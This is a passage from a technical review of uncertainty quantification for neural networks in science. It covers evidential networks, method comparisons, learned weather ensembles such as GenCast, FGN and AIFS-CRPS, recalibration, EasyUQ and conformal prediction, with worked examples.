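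*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) shows that deep ensembles are equivalent to Bayesian neural networks with a completely flexible prior learned from the data. Learning the prior means choosing the distribution over weights, p(θ), that maximises the average likelihood, p(D | θ), under that distribution. The average is highest when the prior puts all its probability on the weights that fit the data best. The posterior is then concentrated on those same weights, and a trained ensemble is a sample of them.

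This equivalence gives only weak support for using the size of the disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. A prior chosen after seeing the data can rule out every model that fits slightly worse, including many that an ordinary prior would leave plausible. In the example with five trees, only one value fits best, so the learned prior gives zero uncertainty about the average. A modeller therefore still has to check an ensemble's intervals against outcomes, even if the ensemble can be described as Bayesian.

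### Evidential networks

Evidential networks try to get both kinds of uncertainty from one network and one evaluation. For regression, the network returns four numbers: a mean γ and three positive numbers ν, α and β. These describe a distribution over the possible means and variances of the outcome. Averaging over it gives a Student-t predictive distribution, with:

aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1)

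epistemic variance = β/(ν(α − 1))

Different splits between aleatoric and epistemic variance can give exactly the same predictive distribution. With α = 3, the outputs ν = 1 and β = 9 give 4.5 m² of each, while ν = 9 and β = 16.2 give 8.1 m² of aleatoric and 0.9 m² of epistemic variance. Both produce the same Student-t distribution with a variance of 9 m², so every measured height has the same likelihood under both, and no amount of data can distinguish the splits through the likelihood.

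The usual training loss has a second term, proportional to |y − γ|(2ν + α), which penalises confidence when the prediction is wrong. This term distinguishes the two cases, but only by being lower for the smaller ν. If ν and β shrank together without changing the curve, almost all of the variance would eventually be labelled epistemic. The split therefore reflects the penalty and other training choices more than the number of similar trees in the data. Haußmann and colleagues cite critics who found that the "epistemic" part does not always behave like a posterior variance and may not vanish with unlimited data. The total variance can still be useful because the outcomes constrain it.

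### How the methods compare

*Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (Psaros et al., 2022) reports an early comparison on small scientific problems. The first task was to fit a curve with a jump, using 32 noisy measurements. Within the range of the data, a Gaussian process, HMC, Laplace, dropout and a ten-member ensemble performed similarly. Their relative errors were 22% to 23%, and the gaps between stated and observed probabilities were typically 7 to 9 percentage points. Variational inference had an error of 29%, and its intervals were 2.5 times as wide as those of the Gaussian process.

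Psaros and colleagues then varied the noise and halved the data. HMC's epistemic uncertainty grew with more noise and fewer measurements, as it should, but dropout's did not. Dropout still had the better average likelihood in all six settings. This score averages the predicted density at the outcome without taking a logarithm, and it is the same improper score that favoured far too narrow pressure forecasts. But dropout was also better calibrated in four of the six settings, because HMC's total uncertainty was too wide. A method can therefore score well on data like its training data even when its epistemic uncertainty does not reflect how much data it was trained on.

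The most relevant test for scientific models combined data with a known equation. A quantity u spreads along a line and reacts at an unknown rate λ(x), with a source f(x):

∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x² − λ(x)u³ + f(x)

The researchers had 66 noisy measurements of u, 15 of f and only 6 of λ. They trained one network for u and another for λ, put both into the equation to calculate f, and compared all three with the measurements. The last method in the table used HMC with a prior learned from 1,000 synthetic examples of λ and f.

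| Method | Relative error in u | Relative error in λ | Calibration error for λ (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 3.7% | 17.3% | 9.7 |
| Variational inference | 6.1% | 15.3% | 8.1 |
| Dropout | 13.5% | 19.5% | 11.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 4.1% | 14.8% | 11.1 |
| HMC with learned prior | 1.6% | 2.6% | 2.5 |

Among the first four methods, HMC and the ensemble predicted u best. The ensemble was also the most accurate for λ, but it was overconfident, and in some places the true λ lay outside its intervals. The learned prior made a bigger difference than the choice among the other methods. It had an advantage, though, because its synthetic examples came from formulas of the same form as the true functions, and the researchers told it the noise level. The result still suggests that with six measurements of λ, good knowledge of its likely shape helps more than a better approximation to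 the posterior.

Haußmann and colleagues compared a Gaussian process, a variational Bayesian network, a repulsive ensemble and a network with conformal intervals on a simple regression problem. All four were about equally accurate and had close to nominal coverage inside the training range, but none was reliable outside it.

Their second test was to classify points from two crescent-shaped groups, using networks small enough for HMC to serve as a reference. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, averaged 0.063 for one network, 0.060 for an ensemble of ten, 0.057 for a repulsive ensemble, 0.049 for variational inference and 0.047 for HMC. These scores varied by 0.007 to 0.010 between repeats, so the test cannot distinguish HMC from variational inference.

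Variational inference ranks differently in the two studies. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard, although deep ensembles did worse than variational inference on the crescents. Haußmann and colleagues warn that their ranking may not hold when the posterior has well-separated peaks or strongly correlated weights, the cases where an independent Gaussian approximation should do worst. No method did best everywhere, even on these small problems, so it seems sensible to choose one by testing on the problem at hand.

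### Computing costs

On the curve with 32 measurements, Psaros and colleagues reported fitting times of 20 seconds for variational inference (which they stopped early), 42 for dropout, 60 for Laplace and 132 for HMC. Training ten ensemble members one after another took 360 seconds, about 36 each, but a team with enough processors can train them all at once. HMC would take longer on larger datasets, since each of its steps uses all the data.

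The compute needed for prediction matters more for a national map. An ensemble of ten has to evaluate ten networks for every pixel, and dropout or a sampled posterior needs one evaluation per draw. Ensemble members can share most of their layers and differ only in the final ones, which takes much less compute. But according to Gillis and Trappenberg, the strongest uncertainty estimates come from separately trained full networks.

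Inference takes even more computation when the unknowns are physical parameters and each trial value requires a slow simulation. If one simulation takes a minute, 10,000 of them in sequence take about a week. In *Amortized Variational Inference for Joint Posterior and Predictive Distributions*, Feng and Huan (2026) do most of this computation in advance. They train networks on many simulated observations, so that evaluating the networks on a real observation quickly gives both the parameters and the prediction.

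### When all the models share an error

All of these methods compare models within a chosen class. If the class cannot represent the truth, more data make the models converge on a wrong answer. Suppose average tree height is 30x² metres, where x is a soil-quality index from 0 to 1, and individual trees scatter around that average by 3 m. The modeller considers only straight lines with constant scatter. With trees spread evenly over x, the best-fitting line is 30x − 5. On the best soil it predicts an average of 25 m, but the true average is 30 m.

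With 100 trees, the fitted line's standard error at that point is about 0.75 m. With 10,000 trees it is 0.07 m, so almost every line from the posterior, or from an ensemble trained on resampled data, lies within 20 cm of 25 m. The misfit raises the estimated noise variance from 9 to 14 m², so part of the 5 m error appears in the aleatoric term, but none of it appears in the epistemic term. As a result, the 95% intervals still contain about 95% of trees overall, but only 78% of those on the best soil.

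Psaros and colleagues found that ensemble members agreed too closely to reflect their errors on a differential equation with random coefficients. They trained each of three methods three times and compared the predicted means and standard deviations of the solution with reference values. At most locations, the errors fell outside the 95% intervals they calculated from the disagreement between runs.

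A wider model class can help. Adding an x² term would remove the error in the soil example, and the predictions of an ensemble that mixed lines with curves would at least differ there. But changing the architecture cannot correct faulty measurements, such as those from the height sensor that always reads too low, and testing against data from the same sensor will not reveal the error.

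## Sampling whole fields: learned weather ensembles

Most of the predictive distributions discussed so far describe one quantity at a time, such as the height of one tree. A weather forecast covers many places and times together, so a correct distribution for each one separately is not enough. Suppose each of 100 map squares in a river basin has a 1% chance of flooding tomorrow. If the squares flood independently, the chance that at least one floods is 63%, and the chance that all of them flood is practically zero. If a single storm would flood either all of them or none, both chances are 1%, even though the forecast for each square is the same.

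The joint distribution contains the missing information because it gives the probability of every combination of values. For global weather, it is far too large to write down. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes the atmosphere at one moment with 84 values at each of about a million grid points, or 87 million numbers. Even a Gaussian distribution over them would need a covariance matrix with more than 7 quadrillion entries.

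Forecasters therefore draw samples. Each sample, called an ensemble member, is a complete possible sequence of weather maps, and the estimated probability of an event is the share of members in which it happens. To estimate the chance that the wind drops at every wind farm on Tuesday evening, a grid operator counts the members in which it does. Within each count, the operator has to use the same member for every farm, because combining one farm's wind from member 7 with another's from member 12 would lose the dependence between the farms' winds.

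Weather centres traditionally make ensembles by running a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting states, with random changes to the model. The usual benchmark is ENS, the 50-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

### Why squared error blurs the map

A network trained on squared error predicts the mean at every grid point, and averaging many sharp weather maps gives a blurred one. Suppose a storm's wind peaks at 30 m/s and falls off along a line through its centre like a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 km. If the storm's position along that line is uncertain by 50 km, the mean wind peaks at 21 m/s. If the position is uncertain by 200 km, as it might be several days later, the mean peaks at 7 m/s, even though the storm reaches 30 m/s in every possible outcome.

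Squared error penalises a sharp forecast with a misplaced storm twice, where the storm was predicted and where it occurred, but penalises a forecast with no storm only where the storm occurred.

Price and colleagues show this blurring in GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model trained on squared error. Its maps lose fine detail as the forecast gets longer, while individual members from GenCast, their newer model, stay sharp for 15 days. The average of 50 GenCast members is about as blurry as GraphCast's output, so a good mean should be blurry. The blur is a problem when someone treats the mean as a possible state of the weather. For example, wind speeds calculated from GraphCast's predicted eastward and northward winds are much too low, because opposing winds cancel in the average.

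Starting a blurry model from many different states does not solve this. Price and colleagues ran GraphCast from 50 perturbed states and scored the resulting ensemble on many targets, each a combination of variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The ensemble had a better CRPS than ENS on 27% of the targets. When they scored the highest value within a region instead of the value at each point, it beat ENS on only 7%. It was also consistently overconfident.

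### Turning noise into one possible future

GenCast is a diffusion model, which generates a sample by removing noise in small steps. Researchers add random noise to a real change in the weather and train a network, the denoiser, to recover the original change. The amount of noise varies from slight to overwhelming, and the denoiser also receives the two preceding weather states.

The denoiser's training loss is a form of squared error, so its guess at high noise is itself a blurred mean. The samples are sharp because the procedure follows each guess only part of the way:

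new value = guess + (new noise level / old noise level) × (old value − guess)

Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass 100 km north of a city (+1) or 100 km south of it (−1). For a value z at noise level σ, the best guess is then tanh(z/σ²). If the random starting value is 1 at a noise level of 2, halving the noise three times and then removing it gives:

| Noise level | Current value | Denoiser's guess |
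|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | |

The first guess is close to zero, which would put the storm almost over the city. As the noise falls, the current value becomes better evidence for one of the two paths, and the sample ends at +1. A starting value of −1 would have ended at −1. A network trained on squared error to predict the path directly would give 0 every time.

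GenCast does this for all 87 million numbers at once. It takes 20 steps, most of which use the denoiser twice, for a total of 39 network evaluations. It also adds fresh noise along the way. Finally, it rescales the result and adds it to the current weather to get the state 12 hours later.

### Training a generator directly on CRPS

A faster approach feeds random numbers into a network that produces a possible future in one evaluation. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presents FGN, Google DeepMind's successor to GenCast, which uses this approach. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar model developed at ECMWF.

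At each training step, FGN's developers run the network twice on the same weather with different random numbers. This gives two predictions, x₁ and x₂, for every variable and location, to compare with the true value y:

loss = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The first part penalises predictions far from the truth, and the second rewards the two predictions for differing. Averaged over many cases, this loss equals the CRPS of the full distribution the network can generate. The ordinary CRPS of a two-member ensemble subtracts only ¼|x₁ − x₂|, which rewards spread too little. If the true outcomes are normally distributed and the network can produce any normal distribution, minimising the ordinary version gives a standard deviation only 38% as large as it should be.

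The corrected, or "fair", CRPS also has a weakness. If x₁ equals y, the loss is zero whatever x₂ is. Lang and colleagues therefore use a mix of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS, which they call "almost fair". In the normal example with two members, the spread that minimizes this loss is about 5% too small.

This training produces realistic maps even though the loss never compares one place with another and so would not penalise unrelated weather in neighbouring towns. Alet and colleagues suspect that FGN avoids such mismatches because all of its randomness at each step comes from 32 numbers, which affect the whole globe through shared network parameters. With so few sources of variation, the easiest way to get the spread right everywhere may be to learn how places vary together.

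They offer this as speculation, but the result is solid. Even a smaller version of FGN with a single network, trained only on one-step forecasts, beat GenCast on almost every measure. AIFS-CRPS uses separate random numbers for every point of an internal grid, and its ensemble members also show realistic variability, so sharing 32 numbers can't be the only design that works.

### From one step to fifteen days

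To forecast further ahead, all of these models take their own output as the next input. GenCast needs 30 steps of 12 hours for a 15-day forecast, and FGN needs 60 steps of 6 hours. Each step uses new random numbers, so the members drift apart as the forecast gets longer.

Small errors can accumulate too. In an early version of AIFS-CRPS, smooth pressure patterns became wiggly after several days because each step added its predicted change to the full detail of the previous state, including its faults. Lang and colleagues fixed this by blurring the previous state before adding the change, so the network has to produce the fine detail afresh. They also used rollout training, with sequences of up to 72 hours. Alet and colleagues used sequences of up to 48 hours, while GenCast was trained only on single steps and stayed stable for 15 days.

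Members can also differ in their starting states and in the network that produces them. Price and colleagues start GenCast's members from different estimates of the current weather. Alet and colleagues train four FGN networks separately, as in a deep ensemble, and generate 14 members with each. They use one network for each member's whole forecast and pool all 56 members with equal weight.

### Better means and better distributions

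CRPS rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it helps to compare a model's CRPS with the error of its ensemble mean and with scores for whole regions.

| Comparison | Error of the ensemble mean | CRPS at single points | CRPS of regional averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast against ENS, 2019 | significantly better on 82% of targets | significantly better on 97.4% | better on 98.1% |
| FGN against GenCast, 2023 | 5.8% lower on average | 6.5% lower on average | 8.7% lower on average |

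GenCast's results suggest that it improved on ENS in the distribution as well as the mean. On at least 15% of the targets, its CRPS was significantly better than ENS's, but its ensemble-mean error was not.

Most of FGN's further gain at single points probably comes from a better mean. For a calibrated normal forecast, the average CRPS is 0.56 times the standard deviation of the errors. Reducing the errors by 5.8% and adjusting the spread to match would therefore lower the CRPS by 5.8%, close to the 6.5% observed. The larger gain for regional averages is consistent with a better joint distribution, though a better mean at large scales would also contribute.

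Price and colleagues also tested the joint distribution by converting wind forecasts into power at 5,344 wind farms and adding up the output of neighbouring farms. GenCast's CRPS was about 20% better than ENS's up to two days ahead and significantly better up to ten days. The test used an idealised power curve and winds 10 m above the ground, well below the height of most turbines.

The cleanest comparison between a learned and a physics-based ensemble is that of AIFS-CRPS with ENS. Lang and colleagues started both from the same states and compared them over eight months of 2024, when ENS had a resolution of 9 km. The AIFS-CRPS version with a resolution of about 30 km did better on most variables, with gains of 5% to 20% for many of those above the surface. For pressure patterns outside the tropics, however, its spread was too wide and matched its errors less well than the spread of ENS did.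 The gain there came from a more accurate mean.

The excess spread probably comes from the extra perturbations that ECMWF adds to the starting states to widen its physics-based ensemble. The learned model makes smaller errors and likely needs less widening. Lang and colleagues report that first tests with adjusted perturbations gave more reliable forecasts.

*FourCastNet 3* (2025) presents a model designed around the geometry of the sphere, with random variation that is correlated in space. The model is more accurate than leading physics-based ensembles, about as accurate as the best diffusion models, and 8 to 60 times faster than both groups. FGN is also 8 times faster than GenCast because it avoids repeated denoising, and it generates a 15-day ensemble member in just under a minute on one chip.

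### Systems in use in late 2026

ECMWF put AIFS ENS, the operational successor to AIFS-CRPS, into service on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). The second version, which replaced it on 12 May 2026, produces 51 members four times a day, each covering 15 days. ECMWF lists ocean waves, snow and tropical cyclone tracks among the additions. The physics-based ensemble still runs alongside it. In December 2026, ECMWF announced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead (*AIFS-SUBS*, 2026).

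The US National Hurricane Center uses a cyclone model built on FGN, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in August 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company trained the cyclone model on global weather and records of nearly 5,000 past storms, so it predicts a storm's path, strength and size directly. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In 2025 it helped the center predict the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa before the storm reached Jamaica.

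The extra day measures the size of the forecast errors, so it does not show whether the ensemble has the right spread. The model also now produces 1,000 members per storm instead of 50. If a storm has a 1% chance of intensifying rapidly, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 independent members will show it, but almost no chance that all 1,000 will miss it. More members reduce sampling error, but they cannot correct a model that gives the event the wrong probability.

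### Spread and rare extremes

Google DeepMind's evidence that GenCast and FGN are calibrated comes largely from comparing spread with error, and for GenCast also from rank histograms. Both models do well on these checks, but Dirkson and Buehner showed that an ensemble can pass them because its errors cancel. Good scores for regional averages and maxima make such cancellation less likely but don't rule it out.

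An ensemble's spread can also be too large for some variables and too small for others. The AIFS-CRPS ensemble, whose spread was too large for pressure patterns, predicted rainfall better than ENS up to about eight days ahead. It did worse than ENS at longer lead times, probably because its rainfall spread was too small.

Rare extremes are harder to check. Price and colleagues found that GenCast predicted temperatures above the 99.99th percentile significantly better than ENS. They describe such heat as occurring roughly once every seven years, so 40 years of training data contain only about six examples for any one place. However, the network can also learn from similar places.

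*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that many learned models persistently underestimate storm intensity, even when they predict the tracks well. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* found that a model with rollout training predicted tracks well but made storms far too weak. A similar model trained without rollout kept most of the gain in track accuracy, and its intensity forecasts were comparable to those of the physics-based model. Learned models can avoid this weakness. Google DeepMind's cyclone model has intensity errors of around 11 knots three days ahead, lower than those of a specialised physics-based hurricane model.

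### Reanalysis as the truth

GenCast, FGN and AIFS-CRPS were all trained on ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather from observations and ECMWF's physics-based model. Their forecasts also start from a similar analysis of current conditions, so the models still depend on the physics-based system they outperform.

The result of an evaluation can depend on which data are treated as truth. When Lang and colleagues scored AIFS-CRPS against analyses, the finer version seemed worse than the coarser one for wind and temperature about 1.5 km up, but it was much better when scored against weather-balloon measurements. Both Google DeepMind teams left rainfall out of their main results because they distrusted the reference data. Price and colleagues point out that scoring against a single analysis also favours ensembles that are too narrow at short lead times, because it ignores uncertainty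 about the current weather.

ECMWF is working on both problems. *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that makes real-time forecasts from observations, without an analysis. ECMWF has also begun producing ERA5's successor and expects to publish the first data in late 2027, according to *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

### Physical consistency

The usual test of realism is the power spectrum, which measures how much a field varies at each spatial scale. A blurred map has too little variation at small scales. *FourCastNet 3* reports realistic spectra for forecasts of up to 60 days, and FGN's spectra mostly match those of real weather for 15 days. But a power spectrum doesn't show where features are, so a map with storms in the wrong places could still pass. The spectrum also doesn't test whether wind and pressure satisfy the equations of motion.

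Some of FGN's humidity maps contain faint honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few, which could force neighbouring points to vary together when they shouldn't. One of their trained networks, which would have supplied a quarter of the ensemble, also produced some unstable forecasts. They noticed the problem in the average spectra for a validation year and retrained that network from a different random start.

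## Correcting intervals on held-out data: recalibration and conformal prediction

Suppose a model's 90% intervals for tree height contain only 80% of the heights measured in plots kept out of training. The modeller can use the errors on those plots to estimate how far off the stated probabilities are, then correct the intervals without retraining the network. Gillis and Trappenberg treat such corrections as complements to ensembles and Bayesian networks, and a modeller can apply them to the output of either.

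### Variance scaling and quantile recalibration

Variance scaling multiplies every predicted standard deviation by the same factor. For normal forecasts, the factor with the best log score on the held-out data is the root mean square of the pulls, (y − μ)/σ. If the mean squared pull is 2.25, the factor is 1.5, and a standard deviation of 3 m becomes 4.5 m. With 200 independent cases and normal errors, the standard error of the factor is about 5%.

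A single scaling factor can't correct errors that differ between inputs. In the earlier example of plantations and old mixed forest, the mean squared pull was already 1, so variance scaling would leave the predicted variances unchanged.

Quantile recalibration also corrects the shape of the distributions. The modeller computes the PIT value F(y) of each held-out outcome and finds R(p), the share of these values at or below p. The corrected cumulative probability is R(F(y)). If 80% of outcomes fall below the model's 90% quantile, that quantile becomes the 80% quantile, and the new 90% quantile might be the model's 96% quantile. This correction is still an average over all inputs, and 100 held-out cases provide little information about the outermost 1% of the distribution.

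### EasyUQ: distributions from past predictions

Both corrections need a model that already returns a distribution. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2022) instead converts single-number predictions into distributions, using only a record of past predictions and outcomes. The method assumes that a higher prediction never means a lower chance of the outcome exceeding any given threshold.

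For each threshold, EasyUQ marks past outcomes above it as 1 and the others as 0. Isotonic regression then finds the closest sequence of probabilities that never falls as the prediction rises, by averaging neighbours that are out of order. For a threshold of 20 m and five past trees:

| Predicted height | 16 m | 18 m | 20 m | 22 m | 24 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured height | 15 m | 21 m | 19 m | 26 m | 23 m |
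| Above 20 m | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

For a new prediction of 21 m, interpolation gives a 75% chance of exceeding 20 m. Repeating this at every threshold gives the whole distribution. The method has no settings to tune, and its distributions have the lowest average CRPS on the past data of any that preserve the ordering.

The ordering can fail when the spread varies. A normal distribution with mean 21 m and standard deviation 5 m gives a 3.6% chance of a height below 12 m, while one with a lower mean of 20 m but a standard deviation of only 2 m gives almost none. Walz and colleagues argue that such violations are usually minor. For a forest map, a bigger limitation is that EasyUQ uses only the predicted number, so it assigns the same distribution to a plantation and a mixed forest with the same predicted height.

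Walz and colleagues fitted EasyUQ to air temperature forecasts from single runs of ECMWF's high-resolution model for 2010 to 2016, and tested it on 2017 and 2018. For forecasts three days ahead, the CRPS was 1.00°C for the single run, 0.74°C with EasyUQ and 0.70°C for ECMWF's ensemble, which takes 10 to 15 times as much computing as one run. A correct normal distribution has a CRPS 29% lower than its median alone, so any reasonable spread would provide most of EasyUQ's 26% gain.

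*Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models* (2024) applies EasyUQ to a learned weather model, separately for each location and lead time. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses it to compare learned and physics-based models on equal terms. The comparison fits EasyUQ on the evaluation period itself, so the scores measure how much information each forecast contains, and a user could not have achieved them in advance.

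### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction also works with single-valued predictions, but it comes with a guarantee on coverage. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, give the procedure:

1. Split the data at random into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Train the model on the training set only.
3. Compute the absolute error of each calibration prediction and sort the errors.
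4. For a target coverage of 1 − α, take the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
5. Add this error to each new prediction, and subtract it, to get the interval.

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 4.9 m, a prediction of 20 m gets an interval from 15.1 to 24.9 m. With only 8 cases, k would be 9, but there is no ninth error, so only an infinitely wide interval has the guarantee. A finite interval needs at least 9 cases for a 90% target and at least 99 for a 99% target.

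The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The network was not trained on any of these 100 cases, so their errors are exchangeable too. If no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.

If the new error's rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration errors are smaller, so the new error is below the 90th smallest calibration error and the outcome is inside the interval. If its rank is 91 or higher, at least 90 calibration errors are smaller, and the outcome is outside. The probability of coverage is therefore exactly 90/100. In general it is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), although ties between errors can only raise the probability of coverage.

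The proof does not depend on the network's accuracy, so a model that predicts 20 m for every tree also gets 90% coverage, but with wider intervals.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (Stent and Boullé, 2026) shows that, when the cases are independent and the errors have a continuous distribution, coverage varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is 3 percentage points, so an unlucky calibration set could give a long-run coverage of 83%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

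### Widths that depend on the input

The basic procedure gives every prediction an interval of the same width. Suppose half the trees are in plantations and half in mixed forest, and the prediction errors are normal with standard deviations of 2 m and 3.74 m respectively. The 90% interval is then ± 4.9 m everywhere, which contains about 99% of heights in plantations and 81% in mixed forest. To contain 90% in each, the half-widths would need to be 3.3 m in plantations and 6.2 m in mixed forest.

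One remedy is to divide each calibration error by a predicted error size, apply the procedure to the ratios, and multiply the result by the predicted error size for each new prediction. A weakness, as Romano and colleagues point out, is that the model of error size has to learn from errors on the training set, which are close to zero if the network has overfitted.

Their own method, conformalised quantile regression (CQR), starts from a quantile network that predicts, for example, the 5% and 95% quantiles. The score of a calibration case is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the predicted interval, with a minus sign if the outcome is inside. The modeller takes the kth smallest score and moves both ends of the interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative. If the score is 0.8 m, an interval from 17 to 24 m becomes 16.2 to 24.8 m. The same proof applies, because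 the outcome is inside the corrected interval exactly when its score is at most the kth smallest.

Romano and colleagues compared neural networks with 90% targets on 11 datasets, with widths in multiples of the average absolute outcome:

| Method | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, constant width | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Split conformal, scaled errors | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| Quantile network, uncorrected | 1.49 | 88.51% |
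| CQR | 1.40 | 90.05% |

CQR gave narrower intervals than the uncorrected network even though it trained on less data. This was partly because the researchers tuned which quantiles CQR's network predicted but did not do so for the uncorrected one. Sesia and Candès (2019) found in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* that CQR also typically gave narrower intervals than another way of combining conformal prediction with quantile regression.

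Constant-width intervals fail badly when a quantity spans several orders of magnitude. Simm, Hoose and Beucler (2026), in *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates*, trained fast emulators of cloud processes, including the rate at which cloud droplets merge into raindrops. For that rate, constant-width intervals from a neural network had 90% coverage overall. They contained almost all the small values, but their coverage of the largest ones was far below 90%. CQR's coverage was about 90% across the whole range. Grouping by the true value can make even good intervals look poor, but the constant width was probably the main cause of the low coverage here.

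Choosing the method with the smaller average width would have favoured the constant intervals, even though they were worse. CQR intervals from one kind of model, a quantile forest, were about 22 times as wide on average, presumably because the few large rates need very wide intervals.

### Conformal predictive systems

An interval for one nominal level cannot give the probability that a tree exceeds 25 m. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2019), in *Computationally efficient versions of conformal predictive distributions*, keep the sign of each calibration error to obtain a whole distribution. In the simplest version, they add each of the 99 signed errors to the new prediction to get 99 possible heights. If 7 of these are above 25 m, the probability of exceeding 25 m is between 7% and 8%. It is a range because the 99 heights divide the line into 100 parts, each with a probability of 1%, and 25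 m falls inside one of them.

If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and a point within each 1% gap is chosen at random, the new outcome's PIT value is uniform. The predictions are then calibrated at every level, but again only on average over inputs.

In this version, every predictive distribution has the same shape, shifted up or down. Scaling the errors by a predicted error size lets the width vary too. *Conformal calibrators* (2019) develops predictive systems that adapt fully to the input. One way is to use the model's own PIT values as scores, which turns quantile recalibration into a conformal predictive system. These distributions are step functions and have no density, so the log score does not apply to them directly. *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions* (2026) proposes a correction that recovers a density.

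Walz and colleagues compared EasyUQ with a conformal predictive system that used the single forecast as its only input. The two had almost the same CRPS for temperature. For daily rainfall at Frankfurt airport one day ahead, EasyUQ had a CRPS of 0.73 mm and the conformal system 0.89 mm, which fell to 0.85 mm after the researchers moved all probability of negative rainfall to zero. The conformal distributions were essentially shifted copies of one shape, which suits temperature but not rain.

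### Coverage at every input

A coverage guarantee for each input would be much more useful than an average guarantee, but Simm and colleagues, citing Lei and Wasserman, note that it cannot be achieved in general. For example, a rare forest type might make up one in a million map pixels. A calibration set of 1,000 trees will almost certainly contain none of it, so the data look the same whether its trees are 10 m or 100 m tall. A procedure that guarantees 90% coverage there, whatever the true height, has to include both heights and every other possible height. With continuous inputs, every exact input is at least this rare, so the intervals would have to be unboundedly wide.

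A modeller can achieve coverage within each of a few large groups, such as plantations and mixed forest, by calibrating them separately. A 90% target requires at least 9 calibration cases per group, and preferably hundreds. Local coverage can also be approximately right if further assumptions hold, such as smooth variation between similar inputs.

### Pixels, time steps and whole simulations

Errors tend to be similar at neighbouring pixels and at successive times in a series, so 100 simulations on a grid of 10,000 points give a million errors but only 100 independent draws.

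For the cloud emulators, coverage ranged from 86.4% to 92.0% across processes and models. Simm and colleagues suggest that chance or mild violations of exchangeability caused this variation. If their 1.6 million calibration points had been independent, chance would have moved the coverage by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Violations of exchangeability are more plausible, since the calibration points came from the same simulated days in 2022 as the training points, and the test points came from days in 2023.

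Similar problems arise for neural operators, networks that map a whole input function, such as the permeability of rock at every point, to a whole solution, such as the pressure. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) pools the errors from every pixel of every calibration simulation, takes one quantile, and claims that the coverage guarantee holds at each location. This does not follow, because if a surrogate always makes its largest errors in the tenth of the domain next to a wall, the pooled 90% interval covers every point elsewhere and none near the wall.

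The solution is to treat each complete simulation as one exchangeable case, which allows any amount of dependence between the points inside it. *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles* (Matlia, Moya and Lin, 2026) proves that pooling the points then guarantees a minimum average share of points covered in a new simulation. With K calibration simulations and many points in each, this minimum is close to (1 − α)K/(K + 1), where 1 − α is the target coverage. For 50 simulations with 30 points each, a 90% target guarantees average coverage of at least 88.24%. Adding points to each simulation barely changes this guarantee, but adding simulations brings it closer to 90%.

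Matlia and colleagues tested this on data from power grids, with networks designed for quantum computers but simulated on ordinary ones. Average coverage was 89.7% both for predicting a 10-second power curve from a voltage curve and for predicting the voltage after a fault. In a third task, predicting the next voltage from a short moving window, coverage was 90.1%. Successive windows overlap, so the researchers kept all windows from one trajectory in the same part of the data.

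Coverage that averages 90% across simulations can still be poor in some of them. Stent and Boullé therefore give each calibration simulation a single score. They divide the true error at each grid point by a predicted error size and, to cover 90% of the domain, take the 90% quantile of these ratios. The kth smallest score then sets the width of the band for new simulations. With 90% probability, the band covers at least 90% of the domain in a new simulation. In experiments on flow through porous rock and on the Navier–Stokes equations, Stent and Boullé report narrower bands than earlier corrections gave, while still reaching the target coverage.

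The choice of guarantee can change the width a great deal. As a hypothetical example, suppose the errors are normal and independent at 10,000 points, with a standard deviation of 1 in half the simulations and 3 in the other half, and the surrogate cannot tell the two kinds apart. With many calibration simulations and a 90% target, the half-widths are:

| Errors used for calibration | Guarantee for a new simulation | Half-width |
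|---|---|---|
| All errors, pooled | 90% of points covered on average | 3.8 |
| 90% quantile of each simulation | 90% of points covered, with 90% probability | 5.0 |
| Largest error in each simulation | every point covered, with 90% probability | 12.7 |

The pooled band covers nearly every point in the easy simulations but only 80% in the hard ones. An engineer checking whether stress exceeds a limit anywhere in a part would need the last kind of band, despite its width.

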